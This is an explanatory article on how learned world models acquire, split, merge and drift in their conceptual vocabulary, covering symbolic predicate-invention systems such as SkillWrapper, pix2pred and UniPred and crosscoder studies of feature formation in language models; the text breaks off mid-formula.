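# How learned world models change their conceptual vocabulary, and whether symbolic abstractions stay stable

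## World models, concepts and symbols

A world model is the part of a learning system that represents the state of its environment and predicts how that state changes. The term covers systems as different as neural networks that predict video and short lists of logical rules. *From Tokens to States* (2026) uses the term for any system that has a set of possible states, a set of possible actions, and a function that maps a state and an action to the next state.

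A learned world model, unlike one written by hand, gets its way of dividing the world into things and properties from data, and further learning can change those divisions. Anyone who wants to read, check or steer the system has to label its internal parts, and a label that was correct may become wrong as the model learns.

### A robot that stacks blocks

Suppose a robot arm faces a table with three blocks on it. A camera takes a picture before and after the arm moves a block. The world model has to predict the outcome of the move from the first picture.

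The pictures are the observations. Most of what they contain (shadows, the grain of the wood) makes no difference to what the arm can do. Latent variables are quantities that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the height of each pile or whether the gripper is full. Rules of change connect the latent variables before an action to those after it.

In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write all this as one probability, p(s′, o′, r | s, a). It is the probability of the next latent state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r, given the current state s and the action a. The reward is a score for how well a task is going, and the block robot can do without it. An encoder works out s from past observations and actions, and some models also have a decoder, which turns a latent state back into a picture. Zidan, Pan and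 colleagues stress that a world model has to capture what matters for prediction and control, not everything in reality. This leaves a lot of freedom in the choice of latent variables.

In *STRIPS-WM*, Ajith and Chamzas (2026) built almost exactly this robot's model, for three identical blocks and three places to pile them. Their data were 5,000 triples, each containing a picture, an action number, and the picture that followed. They gave the system no definition of a block. A neural network first learned to compress each picture into a short code that, together with the action number, predicts the next picture's code. Pictures with the same code count as one state, and the system found 16 states. A hand count also gives 16, with ten ways to share three identical blocks among three piles and six more with one block in the gripper.

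A constraint solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions) then gave every state a string of nine bits and every action a rule. The rules follow STRIPS, a planning formalism from 1971. Each one lists the bits that must be 1 or 0 before the action can happen, the bits it switches on and the bits it switches off. If x is the string before the action, the string afterwards is

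x′ = add ∨ (x ∧ ¬del),

so the action changes what is on its two lists and leaves everything else alone. Finally an image classifier learned to read the nine bits off new pictures. Ordinary planning software could then find a route from a start picture to a goal picture, and on the block task every test plan succeeded.

A person writing such rules would use words. The version in *Text2World* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well language models write world models, uses five predicates, which are symbols that are true or false of objects: clear(x), on-table(x), on(x, y), holding(x) and arm-empty. The action stack(x, y) requires holding(x) and clear(y). Afterwards, arm-empty, clear(x) and on(x, y) are true, while holding(x) and clear(y) are false.

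Most world models in use in 2026 are less tidy. Recurrent latent models, such as the Dreamer family, compress observations into an internal state, part deterministic and part random, and update it at every step. Token-based models, such as IRIS, turn observations into discrete codes from a learned codebook and predict the next codes with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Joint-embedding predictors, such as I-JEPA, predict the compressed representation of what they have not seen and never turn it back into pixels. Language models can also write a world model as a program, and *Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (2025) prints a full set of block-stacking rules in a planning language. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes all three neural families as an encoder plus a transition rule,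 with optional extras such as a decoder or a reward predictor.

### Concepts, symbols and grounding

A concept is a reusable part of a world model that stands for one kind of thing, property, relation or process. "Clear" is a concept in the hand-written block model because it applies to any block and several rules use it. A model's conceptual vocabulary is the set of concepts it has at a given time, which many sources call its "ontology". The *Ontology* page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this theory appears, gives the example of two people, Alice and Bob, who can talk about chairs without trouble because they group almost exactly the same objects together as chairs.

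A symbol is a discrete, separately retrievable item that stands for a concept and combines with other symbols by rules. A concept can exist without a symbol. For example, a neural network may track whether a block is clear through a pattern of activity spread over hundreds of units, with no single item for a planner to look up.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a test for whether such a pattern counts as part of a world model: some simple function, typically a linear one, must map the network's internal activity onto a simplified description of the world. In their example, this function maps a robot vacuum cleaner's internal activity to its position on a floor plan. The function must be simple because a complicated enough one could work out the position by itself. The same kind of function must also fail on the raw input, because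 otherwise the position could be read straight from the camera data and the network would not have had to learn it. Accurate prediction is not enough to pass the test. A lookup table can give the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but few people would say it contains a model of the game. The test leaves out the effects of actions, so it covers only how a world model represents the world.

Grounding is the procedure for determining from raw data whether a symbol applies. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) defines a predicate as a label, a list of the object types it takes, and a classifier that grounds it by returning 1 or 0 for a given state. A large pretrained model proposes the label and then evaluates from images whether it holds. If a newer pretrained model replaces it, every classifier may change slightly even though the labels stay the same.

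Labels can mislead even in a vocabulary of five words. *Text2World* describes clear(x) as "no block on top of x", but its rule for picking up a block makes clear(x) false for the block in the gripper, even though nothing is on top of it. In the rules, clear(x) means something closer to "available to pick up or stack on". Planning researchers know this convention, so the mismatch is harmless. A similar mismatch in a learned predicate is more worrying. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), a robot learned a predicate named NoObjectsOnTop from images, and one of its rules makes that predicate true of a table whenever the robot picks an object off it. If the name is read literally, the rule is correct only when the table held a single object.

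### Changing a belief and changing the vocabulary

If the arm puts a block on top of block B and the model switches clear(B) from true to false, the model has changed a belief without changing its vocabulary. Nine true-or-false predicates can describe 2⁹ = 512 situations, of which Ajith and Chamzas's robot encounters only 16. Every change of belief moves among those 512 situations or shifts probability between them.

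Now suppose the model lacks the property "clear" and then learns it. This tenth predicate doubles the number of descriptions to 1,024, and the model can record a difference it couldn't record before. This is an ontology shift, a change in the conceptual vocabulary itself. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay hosted by the University of Chicago, makes the same distinction using dogs as an example. It calls coming to believe that Fido exists an "ontic" shift, and concluding that dogs don't exist, or that they are a different sort of entity from what one had thought, an "ontological" one.

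The distinction is not always clear. If the vocabulary already includes on(x, y), a new predicate clear(x) could simply abbreviate "nothing is on x". Half of the 1,024 descriptions would then be contradictory, and the only benefit of the new predicate would be shorter rules. Other new predicates express a distinction the vocabulary lacked. Yang and colleagues describe two attempts at stacking that both met the model's conditions for success, although only one succeeded. Their system then adds a predicate that separates the two cases, a step known as predicate invention.

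Vocabularies change in five basic ways:

- adding a concept, as when "clear" enters a model that had only "on the table" and "in the gripper"
- splitting one concept in two, say "clear" into "nothing on top" and "free to grasp", which come apart for a block in mid-air
- merging two concepts, as when a model stops distinguishing the left pile from the right because the arm treats them alike
- dropping a concept that no rule uses any more, such as a block's colour
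- keeping the name while the meaning moves, as when someone retrains the classifier behind "clear" and it starts to reject bare blocks that lean

Ajith and Chamzas found that whole states merged. On photographs of a real dinner table, the first stage of their system produced 111 states, compared with 71 in their hand-made reference. The solver gave many of the surplus states identical bits, which left 71 distinct states. Planning with the merged states succeeded every time, while a search over the original 111 succeeded 93.5% of the time.

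The last change on the list, a drift in a concept's meaning, is the hardest for a human reader to notice because the names stay the same. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a forum essay, speculates that advanced world models will have built-in functions for adding a concept, removing one, chunking two together and expanding one. It doesn't include a function for drift, which makes sense because a meaning can drift without any edit to the vocabulary.

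### Same predictions, different insides

Data alone do not determine which vocabulary a model ends up with. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, noted that the observations a scientific theory implies do not in turn imply the theory, since rival theories may imply them too. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a standard example from Newton's physics, which makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, apply the point to learned models, noting that two models can give every observation the same probability and still contain quite different latent variables.

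As with Newton's drifting universe, two models of the block robot can differ in ways that no test of their predictions would reveal. One model might record only how many blocks stand in each pile and whether the gripper is full, which gives it 16 states. Another might treat the blocks as individuals A, B and C, each of which keeps its identity through every move. It has 96 states, because the three blocks can fill the places in each arrangement in six different orders. The blocks look alike, so both models predict exactly the same pictures, but someone who inspects them will find "block A" only in the second.

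Even when the number of predicates is fixed, their meanings can vary. Ajith and Chamzas's solver found nine bits. Reversing the meaning of one bit in every state and swapping the matching entries in the rules changes none of the predictions. It also changes none of the scores the solver uses to choose among solutions, since those count exceptions and the number of bits each rule touches. Each bit can be reversed independently, so there are 512 equivalent versions. A philosopher could fairly call them one theory in different notation, but a person who reads a reversed bit using the original labels still gets the wrong answer.

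The same problem can arise in neural networks, even though anyone with a copy can inspect every number inside. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a test on networks trained to compute simple logical functions, which were small enough for the researchers to enumerate every candidate explanation. Several circuits (parts of the network) reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network's causal structure equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that a concept decoded from a network's activity may play no part in what the network computes.

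The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin answered the underdetermination argument in 1991 by arguing that two theories count as equivalent only relative to what people can observe at the time. If a dot is painted on one block, the two block models are no longer equivalent, because a model that only counts blocks cannot predict where the dot will go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard rejoinder: at any given time a theory may have some equivalent rival, even if no single rival stays equivalent for long. That seems right, but it says little about whether training will find such a rival. Quine thought people prefer theories that are simple and that disturb their existing beliefs least, and learning algorithms have comparable biases. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that neural networks seem to contain plenty of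 structure people can recognise, which suggests that concepts largely converge in practice. Underdetermination means this convergence is not guaranteed, and Wentworth and Lorell try to recover part of the guarantee through their work on natural latents, a class of latent variables that provably translate between models.

### What depends on stable concepts

Researchers often read a model by training a probe, a small function that predicts some property from the network's internal activity, such as whether a block has nothing on top of it. If the network keeps learning, the old probe still returns an answer for every input, but the answers alone don't show whether the probe still tracks the same property.

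A model's concepts also limit what checking it can reveal. Ajith and Chamzas tested a simulated arm on a table-setting task with 101 known states. Within those states, the classifier read the predicates correctly at least 99.7% of the time, even with disturbances added. But a bad grasp sometimes left an object between two permitted places, a situation the model had not learned to describe. The readings then became unreliable, and the robot never recovered. A check against the recorded transitions would not have revealed the problem, because the rules had reproduced all of them exactly.

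Changes in a world model's concepts matter more when a goal depends on those concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a machine that maximises the number of paperclips, whose world model must include paperclips for the goal to make sense. Writers on AI safety also often use strawberries and diamonds as examples. A designer who wants a robot to fetch strawberries could tie the goal to the camera image, but then a good photograph of a strawberry would satisfy it as well as the fruit. The designer could instead tie the goal to the model's latent variable for strawberries, which works as long as the variable keeps representing strawberries. A goal about diamonds has the same weakness if it rests on a concept of carbon atoms and the model later starts to describe matter in terms of smaller particles.

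*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* calls this difficulty the Pointers Problem. What people value depends on very abstract variables, but a machine's goal is much easier to define in terms of raw sensor readings. The essay argues that a fully readable world model would solve this problem. A commenter objects that a model may well contain several concepts that each roughly match the human one. A designer who finds "the" strawberry variable may then have unknowingly picked one of several candidates, and the difference will show when the robot encounters a fruit that only some of those concepts include.

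## How a symbolic world model adds a new symbol

Vocabulary changes are easiest to follow in a symbolic model because anyone can print its list of predicates and compare it with an earlier one.

Predicate invention, the step that adds a new symbol, usually starts when an action succeeds in one state and fails in another that the model represents identically. A language model or some other source then proposes a predicate that might distinguish the two states. The system grounds the candidate in its recorded data, scores it on all the attempts so far, and keeps or rejects it.

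### From a failed action to a new predicate

SkillWrapper, which Yang and colleagues released in November 2025, starts with no predicates. Its robot has a few ready-made skills, such as Pick and Stack, and can detect whether each attempt succeeded, but it can't initially predict when a skill will work. A language model suggests sequences of skills, and the system favours those that should produce a mix of successes and failures and that pair skills it has rarely tried together.

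The model learns rules from the successful attempts. It replaces particular objects with variables, so that picking up a bottle and picking up an apple count as the same kind of event. It also groups the attempts by the change they produced. Each group becomes one rule, whose preconditions are the facts that were true at the start of every attempt in the group.

Let I be the set of states from which a skill really works, and Φ the set from which the current rules predict that it works. SkillWrapper looks for a new predicate when two attempts at the same skill, starting from states s₁ and s₂, satisfy

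s₁ ∈ I and s₂ ∉ I, but s₁ ∈ Φ and s₂ ∈ Φ.

The rules predicted two successes, but the robot succeeded only once. The preconditions already include everything the successful attempts had in common, so the system can't make them stricter with its existing predicates.

A second trigger, which concerns effects, applies when a skill's success and failure produce the same change in the predicates, so the predicates do not capture what the skill achieved. Yang and colleagues found that the first trigger contributed the most, but the second was necessary for skills that no other skill depends on, such as spreading peanut butter.

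GPT-5 then receives the pair of attempts, with the images taken before each one, and proposes one predicate with a short definition. The prompt lists the current and rejected predicates and rules out properties that a camera can't show, such as "graspable". GPT-5 also grounds the new predicate in every recorded state.

To score the candidate, SkillWrapper relearns the rules as if the predicate were already in the vocabulary, and computes

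score = (successes that some rule allows + failures that no rule allows) / (all recorded attempts at the skill).

It keeps the predicate if the score exceeds a threshold, which Yang and colleagues set at 0.6 in simulation and 0.5 on real robots. It scores candidates for the second trigger the same way, using predicted effects instead of preconditions.

Yang and colleagues prove that once no triggering pair remains, the rules classify every recorded attempt correctly. The proof doesn't guarantee that GPT-5 will propose the predicates needed to reach that point. A second theorem shows that the average error goes to zero as the robot collects more data, but it assumes that GPT-5 reads the predicates correctly.

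### Ten attempts at stacking

To illustrate what a new predicate has to achieve, suppose a robot tries ten times to stack block x on block y. Its model represents all ten starting states the same way, but six attempts succeed and four fail.

One way to judge the vocabulary is by description length, the number of bits needed to state the model and then the data given the model, in a fixed language. If the model can represent only that stacking works 60% of the time, each success takes −log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.74 bits to record and each failure takes −log₂ 0.4 ≈ 1.32 bits. Recording all ten outcomes takes about 9.7 bits.

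Now suppose that y had nothing on top of it in the six successes and was covered in the four failures. With the predicate Clear(y), the outcomes follow from the starting states and take no further bits to record. Adding the predicate therefore shortens the total description if stating it takes fewer than 9.7 bits. If it takes 15 bits, the predicate isn't worth adding yet, but it would be after twenty attempts in the same proportions, whose outcomes would take 19.4 bits to record without it.

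A predicate's complexity is hard to measure when GPT-5 does the grounding. The words "nothing is on top of y" are short, but they pick out the right images only with the help of an enormous pretrained network, so the predicate's complexity depends on whether one counts that network as part of the language.

SkillWrapper avoids the question by counting correct classifications instead of bits. Clear(y) would score 10 out of 10. A useless predicate, true in all ten states, would score 6 out of 10, because the rules would still allow every attempt and six of them succeeded. By the published formula, it would narrowly fail the 0.6 threshold but pass the 0.5 one. With the 0.5 threshold, the useless predicate would enter the vocabulary, and the system would then request another because the triggering pair would remain. A description-length test would reject the useless predicate however few bits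 it took to encode, since it saves none.

One misreading can also sharply lower a good predicate's score. Suppose GPT-5 wrongly judges y to be covered before one of the six successes. In the other five, stacking switches Clear(y) from true to false, but in this one Clear(y) appears to be false throughout. This attempt therefore forms its own group and produces a second rule, under which stacking works when y is covered. That rule allows all four failed attempts, so the score for Clear(y) falls from 1.0 to 0.6. SkillWrapper discards very small groups as noise, which removes the second rule and brings the score back up to 0.9.

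### Names from a pretrained model

Yang and colleagues tested SkillWrapper in a simulated kitchen where a robot with five skills makes burgers. The test had 20 easy problems with solutions of up to seven steps, 20 hard ones with solutions of up to 15 steps, and ten impossible ones, for which the correct answer is that no plan exists. The figures are percentages of problems answered correctly, averaged over repeated runs.

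| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicates and rules written by an expert | 81.0 | 58.1 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper | 74.0 | 40.0 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper, picking at random among the suggested skill sequences | 76.0 | 24.0 | 80.0 |
| The simulator's own eight predicates, with no invention | 79.0 | 22.0 | 42.0 |
| ViLa, a pretrained model that plans from images without predicates | 46.0 | 13.9 | 20.0 |
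| A pretrained model asked for predicates in batches | 23.3 | 1.7 | 63.3 |
| SkillWrapper, trying skills at random | 4.0 | 0 | 100 |

Planning with the simulator's own predicates failed on most of the hard problems, even though those predicates are supposed to describe every possible state without ambiguity. They include nothing equivalent to "clear", and the planner kept trying to pull items from the bottom of a stack. "Clear" only abbreviates "nothing is on x", but rules that can only list predicates of the objects involved can't state that condition without it, so a model may need the abbreviation to work.

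Asking for predicates in batches produced too many of them. The rules gained so many unnecessary preconditions that the planner classified most feasible tasks as impossible, which also explains the method's respectable score on the impossible problems. Random exploration scored perfectly on those problems because it learned too few rules to plan much at all.

Pix2pred, the system in *From Pixels to Predicates*, also gets its predicate names from a pretrained model, but it proposes all the candidates before selecting which to keep. It learns from human demonstrations, six for clearing and wiping a table and ten for operating a juicer. These contain only successful actions, so the system has no failures to compare them with. It starts with a small set of predicates for stating goals.

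A model is prompted to list any predicate that could be relevant, along with synonyms and antonyms, which yields more than a hundred candidates in most domains. The same kind of model labels each candidate true or false at every step of the demonstrations. A hill-climbing search then starts with no predicates and repeatedly adds the one that most improves a planning score, stopping when the improvement becomes too small.

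On a Boston Dynamics Spot robot, pix2pred produced a correct plan in 15 of 15 table-cleaning trials and 10 of 15 juicer trials. The trials included new objects, new rooms and new goals. ViLa, given the same demonstrations as examples, did so in 11 and 5. In simulation, with ten test tasks for each of five random seeds, pix2pred had the highest success rate in four of five domains. One predicate it invented, HandEmpty, let the planner handle burger tasks that began with something already in the robot's hand, which never happened in the demonstrations. ViLa tried to pick up a second object without putting down the first.

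The method failed completely when the researchers skipped the selection step and kept the whole pool. When they used the pretrained model to select the subset, it kept both Raw and Cooked, and both Whole and Chopped, and the resulting rules overfitted. Among near-synonyms such as NextTo and Touching, selection by planning score tends to keep the one that the pretrained model labels more accurately. That makes sense for planning, but the word it keeps may not be the one a person would have chosen.

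### Classifiers trained on effects

A pretrained model can also suggest how actions should affect a predicate, while a classifier trained on the robot's own data handles the grounding. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called UniPred that works this way. For each candidate predicate, a language model lists a value for each action: +1 if the action makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes it false, and 0 if it doesn't change it. For "the hand is empty", picking up a toy gets −1, putting it in the box gets +1, and pushing the box gets 0.

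A neural network learns to output a value for each state, without any images labelled as showing an empty or a full hand. One term of its training loss penalises any change in the output across an action marked 0. The other penalises any failure of the output to switch in the required direction across an action marked +1 or −1.

If the proposed list is wrong, the demonstrations require contradictory answers and the loss stays high. UniPred converts the loss into a score from 0 to 100 and returns it to the language model, which proposes another list. Candidates with a low enough loss enter a pool, and a hill-climbing search like pix2pred's selects from it.

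Wang and colleagues compared UniPred with IVNTR, an earlier method that trains classifiers in the same way but searches for the effect lists without a language model. UniPred learned three to four times faster in the three simulated domains where both worked, with equal or better accuracy. In a tool-matching domain, both solved every test task, but UniPred took about 3.3 hours to learn and IVNTR took 12.5. On a block-stacking test, UniPred solved 81.6% of tasks and IVNTR solved 73.2%.

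They also removed the names of the actions and known predicates from the prompt. Averaged over three simulated domains, test success fell only from 92.3% to 91.9%, but learning time more than tripled. The names speed up the search for a predicate but contribute little to how well the finished model works. The data matter much more. When the language model filled in the domain description once, with no refinement, test success over four domains averaged 25.0%, compared with 94.2% for the full method.

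Some useful predicates can't be captured by listing each action's effects. Before wiping a table, for example, the robot must know that no toys are left on it, and removing a toy makes this true only if it was the last one. UniPred derives such conditions from simpler predicates after each predicted step. Without these derived predicates, neither UniPred nor IVNTR solved any of the simulated table-cleaning tasks. With them, UniPred solved 93.4% of the test tasks and IVNTR solved 91.6%. ExoPredicator, a 2026 system, handles a different case, worlds that also change by themselves.

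Wang and colleagues also ran pix2pred on photographs of two cluttered scenes. It failed to propose HandEmpty and produced no usable model. Even when they gave it the correct predicates, it solved only 33.3% and 18.0% of the held-out tasks, against 92.0% and 98.0% for UniPred. They tested this rival method without specially engineered prompts, and GPT-4o, the model that read the images, is now old. Still, supplying the correct predicates did not solve the problem of recognizing them in the images.

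### Definitions built from older predicates

A third source of candidates is logic. *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that receives each state as a list of facts, predicts the next list, and repairs its rules when the prediction is wrong. The agent adds rules when something changes that it did not predict, and deletes the clauses responsible when a predicted change doesn't happen.

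New rules must fit one of a few templates, such as

P(X, Y) ← Q(X, Z), R(Z, Y),

which links X to Y through some intermediate Z. The agent chooses a template whose left side matches the unexplained change and tries to fill the right side with known facts. If no known predicate fits a slot, the slot becomes a new predicate, and the agent looks for a template that would define it. The process repeats until every definition ends in known predicates or reaches a depth limit. A registry of existing definitions prevents the agent from inventing the same predicate twice.

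The main test was Lava Crossing, a task in the game MiniHack, on a 10 × 10 grid. By step 23 the model had settled at 43 clauses, 28 of which defined invented predicates. One of these predicates stood for moving and appeared in the rules for both changing position and dying. Another stood for moving into lava. The agent first reached the goal in its second episode. PPO, a standard method for training neural networks by trial and error, first succeeded in episode 129 and began to converge only around episode 300. The symbolic model also worked on a larger grid without further learning.

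The comparison favors the symbolic agent, because people had supplied its basic predicates, assigned their types and chosen the templates. PPO started with a pretrained image network but had none of these. The result shows how much an agent can do with a good starting vocabulary in a deterministic, fully visible world, but gives less evidence about where such a vocabulary comes from.

Every predicate this agent invents can be defined from the ones it was given. The new predicates let it shorten its rules and reuse parts of them, but they can't help it distinguish two states that agree on all the basic facts. SkillWrapper and UniPred can distinguish such states because they evaluate their new predicates on the images. But a predicate defined from existing ones adds no perceptual errors of its own, and readers can see exactly what it means from its definition, even if its name is only p5.

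### What happens to the old predicates

SkillWrapper relearns all its rules from the full record after each round of predicate invention, so a new predicate can change the rules that use older ones, even if the older ones keep their names and definitions.

Yang and colleagues present a burger model with two overlapping predicates, on_station, for an item on any work surface, and the narrower on_stove_surface. With both predicates, Place has two rules, one of which applies only to items that can be cooked. Under that rule, a patty placed on any free station ends up on the stove, probably because the patties in the data ended up there. In another comparison, adding the predicate on_cutting_board divided the attempts into such small groups that the learned rules included coincidences as preconditions.

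Old predicates can also become redundant. SkillWrapper's published procedure adds predicates and has no step for removing them, although its rules leave out any fact that never varies. The vocabulary it learned for a two-armed robot has twelve predicates, including LidOff and Closed, which are opposites, and InLeftGripper and HeldByRobot, which always change together in the learned rules. Each duplicate is another predicate that the image-reading model has to evaluate and could get wrong.

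Pix2pred and UniPred don't remove a predicate during a selection run either, even if a later choice makes it unnecessary. But each run starts from an empty selection, so if someone adds demonstrations or candidates and runs the search again, an old predicate competes with the new ones and may not be selected. In UniPred, even a predicate selected again under the same label could have a retrained classifier that classifies some states differently. Both systems learn from a fixed set of demonstrations, so revising the vocabulary means repeating the process. *From Pixels to Predicates* suggests using pix2pred to build a first model from demonstrations, then a system such as SkillWrapper to refine it through practice.

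The agent built by Crespo-Fernández and colleagues adds and deletes clauses while it plays. It deletes a clause when the predicted change fails to occur, which is reasonable when the facts are certain and the world is deterministic. If the facts came from a camera that sometimes misread the scene, the agent would delete correct clauses too.

### When the name and the classifier disagree

A language model can propose a readable name for a predicate, but the classifier may not track what the name describes. Yang and colleagues checked this by hand, comparing the classifier's outputs with the images. They counted a reading of a predicate as correct only if it was right for every object in the scene.

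On a single-armed robot, four of the six predicates were read correctly every time, but gripper_empty and holding were right in only 60% of cases and caused all the planning failures in that experiment. The errors came from one sponge, whose colour was probably too close to the background. On the two-armed robot, the least accurate predicate, at 88.3%, was Coated, which should be true when there is peanut butter on the knife. Average accuracy was 86.7% on the first robot and 98.5% on the second, but averages are a poor guide here because a single wrong reading can make a plan fail.

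Accuracy also varied with the conditions. Under heavy shadow, accuracy for InContainer fell to 73.3%. On the single-armed robot, accuracy for stacked_on fell to the same figure when the researchers swapped in different objects. For example, they say the model may take a small plate for a saucer. In that case the classifier applies "plate" more strictly than the robot's task requires.

Replacing the pretrained model changes which symbols are misclassified. On a set of five images, Qwen3-VL classified gripper_empty correctly every time, compared with 60% for GPT-5, but it recognised a dirty plate 80% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-5.

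The other systems have similar weaknesses. All of pix2pred's failures on the real robot came from misread predicates. Wang and colleagues tested two of UniPred's classifiers on 100 photographs each, with new objects and backgrounds. After they added altered copies of the original images to the training set, the InBox classifier was right 97% of the time and the HandEmpty classifier 88%.

UniPred's training method can produce a subtler mismatch, because its loss requires only that the output switch at the right actions. If the arm always happened to be raised after picking something up and lowered after putting it down, a classifier for "arm lowered" would satisfy the loss as well as one for "hand empty". The two would disagree only on a task that began with a raised, empty hand. The planning score wouldn't expose the mistake either, since it comes from the same demonstrations. Finding it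 would take new situations and someone who knows the right answer. Yang and colleagues had to check their predicates by hand because a predicate invented during learning has no correct labels to check it against.

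## How concepts appear and disappear inside neural networks during training

To track how a neural network's concepts change during training, researchers must first extract them from its internal activity, because the network has no explicit list of predicates to compare over time. Extraction introduces errors, so a concept that seems to vanish may still be in the network.

### Extracting features from activity

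When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents far more quantities than the layer has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many quantities. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies this idea to a robot's control network, where a quantity such as the gripper's action is spread over several numbers.

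A sparse autoencoder, or sparse dictionary, is a simple second network that tries to undo the mixing. It learns a large set of directions in the layer's activity, called features, and rebuilds each list of numbers from only a few of them. If h is the activity, the dictionary computes

z = σ(E h + b) and ĥ = D z + c.

The code z contains one number per feature, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Column i of the matrix D is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty that grows as the code uses more features.

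Suppose a layer has only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, 120 degrees apart, with the first pointing along (1, 0). The codes (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) both rebuild the activity (2, 0) exactly, because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts. The penalty favors (2, 0, 0) because it uses one feature instead of three.

A person or a language model then names each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The name shows only that the feature is active when the concept is present. To find out whether the network uses the feature, researchers have to change its activity and see whether the output changes.

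An obvious way to follow concepts through training is to fit a separate dictionary of features to each checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from one point in training. Researchers then have to match features between dictionaries, because their order is arbitrary and feature 12 in one may not correspond to feature 12 in the next. If a feature for plural nouns has no match in the next dictionary, either the network lost the concept or the dictionary missed it.

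### One code for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by fitting a single dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used one to follow language models through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. If a_t(x) is the activity that token x produces at checkpoint t, then

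f(x) = σ(Σ_t E_t a_t(x) + b) and â_t(x) = D_t f(x) + c_t.

All checkpoints share the code f(x), so feature 12 is active on the same tokens throughout. Each checkpoint has its own decoder D_t, which turns the code back into that checkpoint's activity. The crosscoder minimises

Σ_t ‖a_t(x) − â_t(x)‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i Ω(f_i(x) · ‖d_t,i‖),

where d_t,i is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t, ‖d_t,i‖ is its length, Ω roughly counts the active features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the length in the penalty, the crosscoder could cheat by shrinking its codes and stretching its directions to compensate.

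The length of a feature's decoder vector, or decoder norm, shows how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint. Suppose a feature is active on plural nouns, but the network doesn't distinguish them from singular ones until step 1,000. At earlier checkpoints, including the feature would only add error and raise the penalty, so its norm there shrinks towards zero. From step 1,000 the feature improves the reconstruction, and its norm grows. The vector's direction can also change while the code stays the same, which means the network now represents the concept differently. A probe trained before the change would then read the wrong direction.

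Ge and colleagues tested the decoder norm by training a separate linear probe at every checkpoint to predict when each feature was active. The probes made fewer errors where the norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87, which supports using the norm as a measure of strength. But the labels came from the crosscoder's own code, so the result provides little evidence about whether that code picked out the right concepts.

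### When features form

Ge and colleagues studied two models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, from Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. They fitted crosscoders with up to 98,304 features to a middle layer, using 32 checkpoints between step 0 and step 143,000, 20 of them before step 10,000.

Some features existed in the random network before any training. They dropped sharply and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Once formed, features usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints, which for a feature that formed at step 1,000 means nearly all the rest of training. Their directions were much less stable at first. Around step 1,000, most features turned almost at right angles to their earlier directions, and they kept turning slowly after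 that.

More complex features tended to come later, though the trend was modest. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated at 0.31 with when each feature peaked. The order was clearer for particular types. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction features activate when an earlier token reappears, and they help predict that whatever followed it last time will follow again.

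Prediction error falls fastest before step 1,000, when few of these features exist. Ge and colleagues found that the models were mainly learning how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another, and that the error came close to the lowest value these statistics allow. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the later one the feature learning phase. The total space features occupied in the layer also shrank and then expanded around the turning point, as if the features from the random network had been compressed to make room for new ones.

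To connect features with performance, Ge and colleagues used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb must agree with a noun several words back. They paired each sentence with a version that had a singular subject. They estimated a feature's effect by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two versions by how sensitive the model's preference for the correct verb was to that feature. The features for plural nouns appeared first. One for compound subjects and phrases that follow a noun appeared later, followed by two for the end of such a phrase. The largest contributor alternated among these three.

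Removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted the task, and keeping only those features recovered it. This is good causal evidence for simple grammar tasks at one layer of a small model. It also means a model can keep doing the same task while the concepts it relies on change.

### From tokens to grammatical groups

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied such changes more closely in Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They fitted crosscoders to sets of three checkpoints, chosen where grammar accuracy or the model's internal activity changed sharply. Pythia's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. One set therefore compares Pythia after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

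Their measure starts from the indirect effect of a feature. Let m be the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one. The indirect effect, IE, is the change in m when the feature's activity is set to zero, so a positive value means that the feature was helping. Bayazit and colleagues estimated it from gradients instead of removing every feature in turn. The Relative Indirect Effect at checkpoint c is then

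|IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|).

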